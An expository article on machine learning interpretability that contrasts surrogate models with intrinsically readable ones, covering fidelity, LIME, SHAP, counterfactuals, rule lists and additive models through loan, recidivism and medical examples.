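# When a surrogate model explains another model: post hoc, intrinsic and model-specific interpretability

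## What is being explained when a model is explained

In explainable artificial intelligence, a surrogate model is a simple model fitted to the outputs of a complicated one and interpreted in its place. Banks, hospitals and courts rely on predictive models that nobody can follow in detail, or that their owners keep secret. People affected by a prediction want to know why the model made it, and so do regulators and the engineers who have to repair the system. A surrogate is a common way to answer them, but how well it does so depends partly on what they want explained, which is not always obvious.

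### Models and features

A trained model is a function. It takes features, which are recorded facts about a case (such as a person's age or last year's income), and returns an output, either a number such as a predicted grade or a label such as "grant" or "refuse". A developer chooses the general form of the function. A learning algorithm then sets its adjustable numbers, the parameters, so that the outputs come close to the recorded outcomes of past cases.

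Some forms are much easier to read than others. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher called Laura who wants to predict the mathematics grades of students in Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20. She starts with a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed number and adds up the results. Hers has a single feature, the student's grade in Portuguese:

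$$\text{predicted maths grade} = 10.46 + 0.77 \times (\text{Portuguese grade} - 12.55)$$

The model predicts a mathematics grade of 10.46 for a student with the average Portuguese grade of 12.55, and each extra point in Portuguese adds 0.77 to the prediction. The model's only fitted numbers are 10.46 and 0.77, and both are meaningful to a teacher.

Laura then trains a neural network with three layers on all the features in the data. The network takes weighted sums of the features, passes them through a simple nonlinear function, takes weighted sums of the results, and so on up to the output:

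$$\hat{m}(x) = \sigma_3(W_3\,\sigma_2(W_2\,\sigma_1(W_1x + b_1) + b_2) + b_3)$$

Here $x$ is the list of features, each $W$ is a table of weights, each $b$ is a list of constants, and each $\sigma$ is a function that the developer fixes in advance. On test data the mean squared error drops from 16.0 to 8.9, so the typical error falls from about four grade points to about three. Some of that gain may come from the extra features, since the linear model had only one. However, no single weight has a meaning of its own any more. A large weight in the first layer may raise the prediction, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on all the other weights.

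A decision tree is a third common form. It consists of questions about the features, and each answer leads either to another question or to an output. A tree with three questions is easy to follow, but one with three thousand is much harder, even though each question is just as simple.

The puzzles about explanation arise even for a model smaller than any of these. Suppose a lender records two yes/no features for each applicant: whether their income is adequate and whether their credit record is clean (free of late payments). The lender's model outputs 1, for "grant the loan", only if both are true.

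| Adequate income | Clean record | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Black boxes and their stand-ins

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) points out that a "black box" can be a model that is too complicated for any human to comprehend or one that is proprietary. If a model is complicated but public, an investigator knows which variables go in and what form the function has, and she can try to analyse the parts. If a company keeps the model secret, she may not even be able to submit inputs and see what comes back. COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, seems to be secret but not complicated. Rudin reads its documentation as describing a model that people could interpret if the company published it.

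A neural network can be too complex to understand even when researchers have complete access to it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that researchers can know every weight of a network, calculate its output for any input and alter any part of it with arbitrary precision, and still not understand it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, name size as one of the main reasons. A person cannot hold that many parameters in mind at once, let alone work out what they do together.

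Whether a model is a black box also depends on the person. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, adopts the philosopher Paul Humphreys's idea that a system is opaque *to someone* who lacks knowledge of the elements that matter for explaining it. Zednik's running example is a bank's system for scoring loan risk. A clerk who does not know that birth dates must be entered as year, month, day cannot operate it. An engineer who knows the date format may still not know which internal variables to change when the scores are wrong. The system is opaque to both of them, but they need different information.

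The target model is the model that makes the predictions and that somebody wants explained. The surrogate model is a second model, fitted to the target's outputs and interpreted in its place. Rudin describes the most common sort of "explanation" as a separate model that is supposed to replicate most of a black box's behaviour. In her example, an explanation might be that the black box gives a higher risk of default to loan applicants who have fallen behind on the credit they already have.

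The two models are fitted to different data. The lender's model, if a learning algorithm produced it, was fitted to records of who repaid. To build a surrogate for it, an analyst collects applications, notes the output of the lender's model for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs without using any data on repayment.

Accuracy measures how closely a model's outputs match the world, while fidelity measures how closely a surrogate's outputs match the target's on a stated set of inputs. Suppose an analyst has repayment records for 100 past borrowers. The target classifies 80 of them correctly, and the surrogate gives the same answer as the target for 95. If the target was right about all five borrowers on whom they disagree, the surrogate's accuracy is 75%. If the target was wrong about all five, the surrogate's accuracy is 85%. In the second case the surrogate predicts repayment better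 than the target does, but it misdescribes the target for those five borrowers, because a perfect copy would reproduce all 20 of the target's mistakes.

The 95% agreement was also measured only on those 100 borrowers, and it may not hold for applicants who differ from them. The remaining 5% matters too. Rudin remarks that a copy with 90% agreement is wrong a tenth of the time, and a reader may not know whether her own case is among the errors.

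### Behaviour, computation, world

Fidelity measures only how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original model's. People who ask for an explanation often want something else, but the difference is hard to see in ordinary sentences such as "the lender refuses late payers".

It is true as a description of the target's input-output behaviour, because both rows of the table with a 0 for clean record end in a 0.

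A listener may also take "it refused you over your late payments" to mean that the late payments caused the refusal inside the program. Whether that is true depends on how the program reaches its answer. One program could check income first and stop if it is too low. Another could check the payment record first. A third could add the two values, each 0 or 1, and grant the loan if the sum is 2. All three produce the same decisions. But the program that checks income first refuses an applicant with a low income and a history of late payments without consulting her record, so the explanation is false of its computation, though it is true of the program that checks the record first.

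The listener may instead take the sentence to mean that late payers are bad risks, which is why the lender turns them away. That is a claim about borrowers, whose behavior the model is supposed to predict. It could be false even if the lender refuses every late payer who applies, because most of them might have repaid.

Suppose a second lender's model has no payment records. It uses the number of store cards each applicant holds, and among this lender's applicants, the people with many cards happen to be the late payers. An observer would find that the lender refuses late payers. But the model doesn't use payment history, so an applicant who clears her record and keeps her cards will be refused again next year. Rudin gives a higher-stakes example. Most models that predict rearrest use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both, a surrogate that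 uses race could match such a model's predictions fairly well, and a defendant who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the model itself uses race.

An analyst who can submit made-up applications can detect where the store-card model goes wrong, but not where the program that checks income first does. She can test the store-card model by entering someone with many cards and no late payments and checking the result. No made-up application will reveal the order in which a program checks two features, because the outputs are the same for every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural* faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the model, which is what fidelity means here, and *explanatory* faithfulness if its steps match the model's internal steps. They add that matching outputs are not enough for explanatory faithfulness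 when different algorithms produce those outputs.

Zednik makes a similar three-way division, based on David Marr's levels of explanation in cognitive science. *What*-questions are about the function from inputs to outputs, *how*-questions are about the variables and steps in between, and *why*-questions are about the regularity in the environment that the function tracks. Answering a *why*-question means showing that the function and the regularity correspond. Zednik illustrates this with a story, probably apocryphal, of a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. The network sorted the pictures correctly by tracking the weather, since all the friendly tanks had been photographed in sunshine and all the enemy ones under cloud.

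In the loan case, Zednik assigns what-questions to the clerk who enters the data, how-questions to the engineers, and why-questions to both the examiner who suspects discrimination and the applicant. Assigning why-questions to the applicant is debatable. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) also discuss an applicant rejected by a bank, and they argue that she needs an explanation of the particular model the bank uses. That seems right if she wants to do better next time, because the bank's model determines the outcome even where it reflects nothing real about borrowers.

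Chen and colleagues support the distinction with experiments on attributions, which are measures of how much each input feature contributed to an output. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a health survey of 25,535 people, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. When they calculated attributions in a way that broke the statistical links between features, body mass index got a contribution of zero. When the calculation preserved those links, body mass index got a nonzero contribution because it correlates with features the model uses. That contribution reflects a real relationship in the data, but it would be false to conclude from it that the model uses body mass index.

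Which calculation worked better depended on the goal. For a model of loan default, Chen and colleagues ranked each applicant's features by attribution and replaced up to ten of the top-ranked values with the average. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking ignored correlations. They also took real gene-expression data and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. With a model that used few genes, the ranking that followed correlations recovered more of the 40. The models were simple, and the 40 relevant genes were known only because the drug response was simulated. Within those limits, the results show that an explanation can describe the model well and the world poorly, or the reverse.

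Freiesleben and colleagues make the corresponding distinction between two kinds of work, and complain that interpretability research regularly confuses them. An auditor studies a model to learn about the model itself, and approaches it with suspicion and a standard to judge it by. A scientist, who studies a model to learn about the phenomenon it represents, has to trust the model first.

### The question about copies

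Suppose an analyst has fitted a small, readable surrogate to a large target model, and the two agree on nearly every case she has tried. If she comes to understand the surrogate fully, does she also understand the target?

Someone who studies a surrogate model might learn how the target model behaves, either on the cases she tried or on all cases. She might also learn which features the target depends on, or the steps by which it computes its outputs. If the target is a lending model, she might even learn something about borrowers. High fidelity is evidence about the target's outputs, and any conclusion beyond those outputs needs further argument.

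Researchers disagree about whether to call what a surrogate model provides an "explanation". Rudin would replace the word with "summaries of predictions" or "trends". Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) take a milder position in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They compare simplified models to a do-it-yourself kit that a trained practitioner can use to answer what-if questions, and distinguish this from what philosophers and sociologists call an explanation. They also cite the statistician George Box's line that all models are wrong but some are useful, which leaves open what a surrogate is useful for.

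An explanation of the toy lender is easy to check because the lender has only two features and its program is known, so anyone can compare the two. Schuster and Boge point out that there is typically no such ground truth for the deep networks people most want explained, and so no agreed standard for judging an explanation right or wrong.

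## Three distinctions that are often confused

Researchers classify methods for explaining a model with three pairs of terms: intrinsic or post hoc, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global. The first pair is about whether a person reads the model that is in use, the second about the access a method needs, and the third about the range of inputs an explanation covers. People often confuse these distinctions, for example by using "post hoc" to mean "with a surrogate". Fitting a surrogate is only one way to explain a model, and none of the three pairs specifies whether a method does so.

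### Intrinsic and post hoc

A model is intrinsically interpretable if its developer constrained its form so that people can read the model itself. Laura's regression on Portuguese grades is an example. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure, run after training, that does not change the model being explained.

Later surveys often trace the contrast to Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton complained that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant. He sorted the meanings he found into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post hoc explanation, which addresses the question "what else can the model tell me?" He used human beings as his example of post hoc interpretability. People give reasons for their decisions even though nobody can follow what their brains did, and the process that produces the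 reasons may be distinct from the one that produced the decision. Lipton warned that developers who optimize explanations to sound plausible could reproduce this separation in software, deliberately or not. He also said that his division was not absolute, since some post hoc techniques try to work out what a model's parameters do.

Christoph Molnar's online textbook gives narrower definitions, which many practitioners now learn first. In an early version of its classification, *Taxonomy of Interpretability Methods*, interpretability is intrinsic if it comes from restricting the model's complexity, and post hoc if it comes from analysing the model after training. Molnar adds that post hoc methods also work on readable models. For example, permutation feature importance shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the model's error grows. An analyst can apply it to a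 three-question decision tree, even though she could also read the tree directly. The two terms are therefore not strict opposites, because "intrinsic" describes a model and "post hoc" describes a procedure. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026) still contrast them in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, which presents readable models as a rival paradigm to post hoc explanation.

The same model can also provide post hoc explanations in one use and be intrinsically interpretable in another. Suppose an analyst fits a small tree to the outputs of a bank's neural network. While the bank uses the network to decide on loans, the tree is a surrogate, and any explanation she draws from it is post hoc. If the bank then retires the network and uses the tree instead, the tree becomes an intrinsically interpretable model, even though the tree itself hasn't changed. A customer who sees only the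 tree can't tell whether the bank uses it to decide on loans or only to explain the network.

### Model-agnostic and model-specific

A model-agnostic method needs only the target's inputs and outputs, so an analyst can use it on any model. A model-specific method uses the structure or internals of one class of model. The chapter *Methods Overview* in the current edition of the textbook describes the typical agnostic method as four steps: sample some data, change it, get the target's predictions for the changed data, and aggregate the results. Permutation feature importance follows these steps exactly.

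Post hoc methods can be model-specific or model-agnostic, so "post hoc" and "agnostic" are not synonyms. *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models* (2019) divides post hoc methods into these two groups. For example, searching for the images that most strongly activate one neuron in a trained network is a post hoc method, but it is model-specific because it requires access to the neuron.

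Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the best-known case for agnostic methods in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They wanted to separate the explanation from the model altogether, and they argue first that this leaves the developer free to choose any model. For example, a model that decides whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion has to handle a huge vocabulary and interactions such as negation, and they doubt that a short list of rules or a small tree could do this accurately. They have the same doubt about images and sound.

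A model-agnostic method also leaves the form of the explanation open. One user wants to know what evidence supported a prediction, another what evidence counted against it, and a third what would have changed it. Users also differ in how much they will read. Ribeiro and colleagues cite one case in which people considered 41 rules overwhelming and another in which a user patiently worked through 29,050. The developer of an interpretable model has to choose the form and level of detail before training, whereas an agnostic method lets the analyst choose them later for each reader.

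Their third freedom is that an explanation can use different terms from the model's own. Many language systems convert words into embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that mean nothing to a reader, but an agnostic explanation can still be about words. Ribeiro and colleagues explained why two classifiers both rated the sentence "This is not bad." positive. One was a logistic regression on single words, and the other was an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequences, trained on sentence embeddings. Both explanations used the same kind of bar chart, which gave each word a weight.

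The chart for the LSTM gave positive weights to both "not" and "bad". According to the paper that presented the chart, only the combination of the two words was responsible for the prediction, but the chart could not show combinations. A reader could easily conclude that "bad" on its own indicates positive sentiment. The freedom to choose the terms of an explanation is useful, but an analyst can also choose terms that fit the target model badly.

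They also argue that a company can replace its model without retraining the staff who read the explanations, and can compare rival models in a single format. But they acknowledge drawbacks. A very complex model may have no global explanation that people can follow, and local explanations of it may conflict, because the model may use a feature differently depending on the other features. If the law requires an exact explanation, a black box may be unacceptable however well someone explains it. A readable model is also easier to correct using feedback from users.

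These arguments show that agnostic methods are convenient and let developers keep accurate models, but not that an agnostic explanation is true of its target. Keeping an accurate model is an advantage only if readable models are less accurate, which Rudin disputes for structured data with meaningful features.

### Local and global

A local explanation covers one prediction and nearby inputs, while a global explanation covers the model's whole range of inputs. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a local approximation as accurate only for a "slice" of the model. In the two-feature loan model, the decision for anyone with an adequate income depends only on the payment record. That local explanation is correct for those applicants but false for applicants with low incomes, whom the model refuses whatever their record.

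"Global" has two meanings. Laura's regression equation is global because anyone who reads it can work out what the model will predict for any student. Most global methods in Molnar's chapter instead describe the model's average behaviour across a dataset, which may not match its behaviour for any individual in it.

Some classifications merge this pair with the first one. The University of York's *interpretability techniques* guidance classes every intrinsic technique as global, reasoning that a model cannot be simple enough to understand for some decisions but not for others. A large decision tree seems to be a counterexample. In a balanced tree with 4,096 leaves, the path from the root to any leaf has only 12 questions, so a clerk can read the ones that led to a refusal in a minute, though no one could take in the whole tree. Lipton notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than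 the length of such a path. He concludes that trees and linear models are not intrinsically interpretable as a class, since a deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Molnar handles such cases better than the York guidance by distinguishing models that people can read entirely from those in which they can read only some parts or only individual predictions.

### Explaining without a surrogate

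Ribeiro and colleagues mention in passing that model-agnostic methods can fit a readable model to the target's predictions, change the target's inputs and observe how its predictions change, or do both. A method that only changes inputs never produces a second model.

A partial dependence plot works this way. It shows how the target's average prediction changes with one feature. The analyst picks a value $v$ for that feature, gives it to every case in her data while leaving the other features alone, and averages the target's outputs:

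$$\text{PD}(v) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v, z_i)$$

Here $f$ is the target and $z_i$ denotes the other features of case $i$. Suppose six of ten loan applicants have an adequate income. If the analyst sets all ten payment records to clean, the target grants six loans, so the average is 0.6. If she sets them all to not clean, it grants none and the average is 0. The plot therefore rises from 0 to 0.6, and both values are averages of the target's own outputs.

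The plot can still mislead. A clean record decides the outcome for six of the applicants and has no effect on the other four, but the plot shows the same line from 0 to 0.6 that it would if a clean record raised everyone's chances by 60 percentage points. If features are correlated, the analyst may also be averaging over made-up applicants who resemble nobody real. Neither problem is a mismatch between a surrogate and the original model, because the plot doesn't use a surrogate.

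A counterfactual explanation is the local relative of this method. The analyst looks for a case $x'$ that is as similar as possible to the actual case $x$ but gets a different output. For a refused applicant, that means finding

$$\arg\min_{x'} \, d(x, x') \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x') = 1$$

where $d$ measures how different two applications are. For someone with an adequate income and late payments, the nearest successful application has a clean record and is otherwise the same. For someone who fails on both features, no single change is enough. She would have to change both, which is worth knowing before she spends a year repairing her credit record.

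Anyone with access to the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered application. Molnar considers counterfactuals well suited to justifying individual decisions because they faithfully reflect the target's raw predictions. He is more cautious about LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for computing attributions, which he describes as "a kind of 'model'" on top of the one being explained. His claim about counterfactuals concerns only the target's behaviour, not its internal steps. In a model with many features, the choice of $d$ also partly determines which counterfactual the applicant receives.

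So a post hoc method need not involve a surrogate. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, treat surrogate fitting and the direct generation of explanations as separate problems, both of them post hoc. Rudin's complaint about imperfect copies is therefore serious for surrogates, but it does not apply to a counterfactual that someone has checked on the target model. A critic of counterfactuals needs another objection, such as that the altered applicant could not exist. Surrogates need not be model-agnostic either, since Burkart and Huber allow for surrogate methods that work on only one class of model.

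*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020), a survey by Molnar and two colleagues, describes the surrogate approach as a mixture of two others. The analyst collects the target model's responses to data, which she has often altered, then fits a simple model to those responses and interprets its components. She can make mistakes at either stage, by choosing the wrong inputs or by reading something into the simple model's components that is not true of the target.

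### Hard cases

If a regression makes the predictions, reading its coefficients is intrinsic, model-specific and global interpretation. If the regression is a surrogate for another model, reading them is part of a post hoc explanation. Even when the regression makes the predictions, the labels aren't clear-cut, as Molnar shows with the Shapley value, which divides a prediction among the features and is usually computed with model-agnostic methods. For a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is exactly its value times its coefficient, minus the average of that product. A student with 15 in Portuguese gets 0.77 × (15 − 12.55), or about 1.9 points above Laura's average prediction. An analyst who didn't know the equation could get the same 1.9 by querying the model. The labels therefore describe how someone obtained a number, which can't be determined from the number alone.

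A gradient map for an image classifier shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. It is post hoc and local, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. The method requires the model's derivatives, so it is specific to models that have them. The gradient resembles a surrogate in that it gives the slopes of a linear approximation to the model at one point, but the analyst calculates those slopes from the model's own operations instead of fitting a second model to its outputs.

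LIME fits a surrogate by training a simple model, usually a linear one, on the target's outputs for altered versions of a single case. SHAP is harder to classify because the name covers several procedures for estimating Shapley values. KernelSHAP fits a weighted linear model to the target's outputs and works on any target. *An Investigation of Interpretability Techniques for Deep Learning in Predictive Process Analytics* (2020) describes TreeSHAP as a variant for tree-based algorithms. TreeSHAP calculates the values from the structure of the trees without fitting a surrogate. If both procedures treat missing features in the same way, they estimate the same quantity, although only TreeSHAP needs access to the model's internals.

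| Case | Intrinsic or post hoc | Access needed | Range | Surrogate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence plot | Post hoc | Inputs and outputs | Global, as an average | No |
| Counterfactual explanation | Post hoc | Inputs and outputs | Local | No |
| Coefficients of a small regression in use | Intrinsic | The model's own form | Global | No |
| Tree in use with thousands of leaves | Intrinsic for one path only | The model's own form | Local | No |
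| Gradient map | Post hoc | Derivatives | Local | No |
| LIME | Post hoc | Inputs and outputs | Local | Yes |
| KernelSHAP | Post hoc | Inputs and outputs | Local | Yes |
| TreeSHAP | Post hoc | Structure of the trees | Local | No |
| Small tree fitted to a network's outputs | Post hoc | Inputs and outputs | Global | Yes |

Not everyone thinks so many columns are worthwhile. Søgaard compared ten existing taxonomies and found that most separate local from global methods and intrinsic from post hoc ones. He argues that the further dimensions all bring inconsistencies or redundancies. Some inconsistencies do exist. Burkart and Huber, for example, list Shapley values among direct explanations and SHAP among local surrogates, which is confusing until one knows which SHAP procedure they mean. But the last column does not look redundant, because counterfactuals and LIME have the same entries in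 the other three columns and only LIME depends on a copy.

### The intrinsicality condition

Some researchers use the last column to decide whether a method explains the target at all. In *Greybox XAI*, Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues (2022) include intrinsicality among their conditions for a good explanation. Let $f$ be a classifier that maps inputs in a set $\mathcal{X}$ to labels in a set $\mathcal{Y}$. An explanation of $f$ is intrinsic if it depends only on elements, parameters and operations present in $f$, $\mathcal{X}$ or $\mathcal{Y}$. They argue that if an explanation depends on anything else, nobody can be sure that it doesn't distort the real grounds for the decision.

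They apply the condition to two examples. A linear regression passes, because its explanation consists of its own parameters multiplied by the input. LIME fails, because its explanation depends on a second model $h$ that is not part of $f$. They conclude that LIME explains the prediction of $h$, not that of $f$.

Bennetot and colleagues built a two-stage system to meet the condition. A neural network marks the parts of an object in a photograph, such as ears or a muzzle, and a logistic regression then names the object from the list of parts. The system uses both stages to name the object, so the regression's weights are part of the model that makes the decision. However, Bennetot and colleagues concede that the system cannot explain why the network found those parts.

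Their condition does not include fidelity, so a surrogate that agreed with its target on every possible input would still fail it if the explanation depended on parameters that the target does not contain.

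## Models built to be read directly

To build a model that people can read, a developer has to restrict its form before training. Rudin thinks the right restriction depends on the domain, so she gives no general definition of a readable model. Some restrictions keep the model small enough to understand as a whole. Others guarantee only, for example, that the predicted risk never falls as the number of late payments rises.

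### Lipton's three criteria

Lipton found that people who call a model transparent may be talking about the whole model, its parts or the way it was trained.

A model is *simulatable* if a person can work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in a reasonable time. Laura's regression on Portuguese grades easily meets this definition, since it needs one subtraction, one multiplication and one addition. Lipton admits that "reasonable" is subjective, but a network with millions of weights is too large for a person to work through under almost any definition of the word.

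A model is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. A linear model with 500 named features could be decomposable even though nobody would want to simulate it. Conversely, a regression on three numbers from a word embedding takes seconds to calculate by hand but isn't decomposable, because the numbers have no intuitive meaning.

*Algorithmic transparency* is about training. Training a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, even on new data. Deep networks have no such guarantee, although their training methods work well in practice. This criterion is the least useful to a person who has been refused a loan, since she wants to know about the model used in the decision rather than how its developer trained it.

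Models usually called interpretable meet different criteria. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes small decision trees as simulatable and additive models as decomposable. It classes nearest-neighbour prediction, which copies the outcomes of the most similar past cases, as transparent only in its algorithm.

### Scores and rule lists

A scoring system is a linear model with few features and whole-number points. Rudin gives an example that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. An algorithm produced it from data, but it looks like something a committee could have written. It has five lines. Being 18 to 24 at release adds a point, being 40 or older subtracts one, and the other three lines each add a point for something in the arrest record. The total converts to a risk:

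$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,1 - \text{score}}}$$

A 45-year-old with no earlier arrests scores −1, a risk of 11.9%, while a 22-year-old with none scores 1, a risk of 50%. A reader can see how much each fact contributed to the total and what would have changed it. A judge reading the chart can also see that employment doesn't affect the score, because it isn't among the five lines.

A rule list is a sequence of if-then statements. CORELS, short for Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists, is an algorithm that learns such lists, and Rudin prints one that it learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts arrest within two years:

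1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The rules are applied in order, so the first rule determines the prediction for a 19-year-old man with five prior offences, and his record has no effect. Readers can see this order on the page, unlike the order of checks inside the lender's program.

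CORELS looks for the list that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \neq y_i] \;+\; \lambda \times \text{size}(f)$$

where the first term is the share of training cases that the list $f$ gets wrong and size is the number of rules. The constant $\lambda$ is the price of a rule. If it is 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the training error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. Algorithms for scoring systems solve a similar problem, with a smoother measure of error and with points that must be whole numbers from −10 to 10.

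Older tree-building methods add one condition at a time, and Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would do. If such a tree performs badly, the analyst can't tell whether the model's form is too restrictive or the search was poor. CORELS proves that its rule list is the best available, and on the Florida data it does so in under a minute. If that list is still inaccurate on its training data, the analyst knows that the cause is the model's form or the penalty for each rule.

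### Additive models

A generalized additive model replaces the fixed multipliers of a linear model with curves:

$$g(\hat{y}) = b_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$$

Each $f_j$ is a function of one feature, $b_0$ is a constant and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. When the model predicts a quantity such as a grade, the link function $g$ leaves the prediction unchanged. For yes/no outcomes, $g$ usually converts a probability into log-odds, so that the sum can take any value. If every $f_j$ is a straight line, the model is an ordinary linear one.

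The developer gives up interactions, so no feature can change the effect of another. The curve for income, for example, is the same for people with clean records and people with late payments. In exchange, a reader can look at each curve separately without missing anything.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is the additive model that appears most often in recent comparisons. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025) traces it to Microsoft Research. Boosting builds a model from many small trees, each of which corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. In an EBM, each tree uses a single feature, so all the trees for income add up to one income curve. Developers often allow a few terms for pairs of features, which people can view as heat maps. To explain a prediction, an analyst reads one value off each curve and heat map. These values add up exactly to the model's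 score before the link function converts it, so she doesn't have to estimate the contributions as she would with LIME.

Lipton recounts an example from Caruana and colleagues, in which a model of death from pneumonia assigned less risk to patients who also had asthma. Those patients did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care. In an additive model, asthma would have its own term with a negative value, and a doctor could spot it. She could conclude that the model lowers its predicted risk for patients with asthma, but not that asthma protects them.

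### Networks with a readable last stage

Points and curves are of little use for photographs, because a single pixel means nothing on its own. People usually explain a visual judgement by pointing at parts of the picture, so Rudin's group built networks that do something similar, using a prototype layer near the end. During training, this layer picks out parts of training images that are typical of a class, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. The network then measures how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each prototype, and the weighted sum of those similarities determines the label.

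The label can depend on the photograph only through its similarities to stored examples. A reader can therefore conclude that the network called the bird a clay-colored sparrow because it rated the head, throat and feathers as close to certain examples. Rudin stresses that these are the model's actual calculations, not an explanation produced afterwards. However, the earlier layers compute the similarities, and nobody has made those layers readable. The network may rate two throats as alike because of their colour, texture or lighting, and the heat map looks the same in each case.

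A concept bottleneck model restricts the middle of a network differently. The developer chooses a list of concepts, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and labels the training images with them. The first stage of the model predicts a score for each concept, and the second stage predicts the species from those scores alone. The system that Bennetot and colleagues built has a similar structure, in which a network marks the parts of an object and a regression identifies the object. If a concept bottleneck model wrongly scores a beak as hooked, a user can intervene by correcting the score and see whether the predicted species changes.

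The weakness of this design is leakage, in which a concept score carries information about something other than the named concept. Suppose two species both have black wings, but one lives at sea and the other in forests. A network trained to identify the species may give "black wings" a score of 0.95 when the background is water and 0.85 when it is trees. A person reads both scores as "yes", but the second stage can tell the species apart with a cutoff of 0.9. The label then depends on the background, even though no listed concept describes it. The developer can prevent this by rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the second stage uses it, but the model then loses accuracy if the listed concepts aren't enough to distinguish the species.

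### What a faithful explanation leaves open

Rudin's main claim for all these models is that they provide their own explanations, "which are faithful to what the model actually computes." This is almost true by definition for a rule list, since the model is its own explanation, but it is true only of the last stage of a prototype network or a concept bottleneck model.

Even a fully readable model can mislead people about the world. Suppose a lender records the same debt twice, once in its own files and once from a credit bureau, and the two figures $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Then these three scores make identical predictions for every applicant:

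$$2x_1 \qquad\quad x_1 + x_2 \qquad\quad 3x_1 - x_2$$

In the third, the credit bureau's figure has a negative coefficient, as if owing money to other banks were a good sign. The coefficient correctly describes the formula, because raising $x_2$ on its own would lower the score, but it is not evidence about borrowers. Rudin acknowledges that strong correlations can produce very different linear models with exactly the same performance. Similarly, Lipton points out that a model may link flu vaccination with higher or lower flu risk, depending on whether its features also include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

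Size also limits how easily people can read a model. Billa and colleagues capped their decision trees at six levels because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. But a full six-level tree has 64 leaves, and Rudin cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once.

Rudin answers that a long model can still give each person a short and complete reason. A lender might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as "at least four bad past trades" or "a recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades". The lender can fully explain a refusal by showing the applicant one condition she meets. This doesn't work for approvals, because a successful applicant would have to check that she met none of the conditions. It also doesn't help an auditor who wants to understand the lender's policy.

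### Does readability cost accuracy?

Many developers would use readable models if they thought these predicted as well as the alternatives. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be readable. She reprints a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises, and points out that its axes have no units and that it isn't based on data.

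Her best-known counterexample is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors, while the CORELS list uses age, sex and prior offences. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compared the two on the Florida records that the news organization ProPublica had used to analyse COMPAS. Over ten splits of the data, mean accuracy was 0.665 for lists learned by CORELS and 0.660 for COMPAS, a negligible difference given standard deviations of nearly 0.02. Both had much higher true positive and false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones, so the short list is easier to inspect but not obviously fairer.

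The comparison is good evidence that courts gain little from the extra factors, which also create more chances for error. Rudin notes that if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all COMPAS surveys will contain an error. The comparison is weaker evidence about machine learning. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so its accuracy doesn't show what a complex learned model would achieve on the same data. Rearrest may also be hard for anyone to predict. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) cites research in which tools like COMPAS were no more accurate than people without expertise.

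Rudin also cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition whose organizers told entrants to build a black box and explain it. Readable models did just as well on the data, and an additive model won a prize. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Her team gained much more by reading the models, finding mistakes in the data and starting again. If she is right, benchmarks on fixed datasets understate the value of readable models, because nobody repairs the data.

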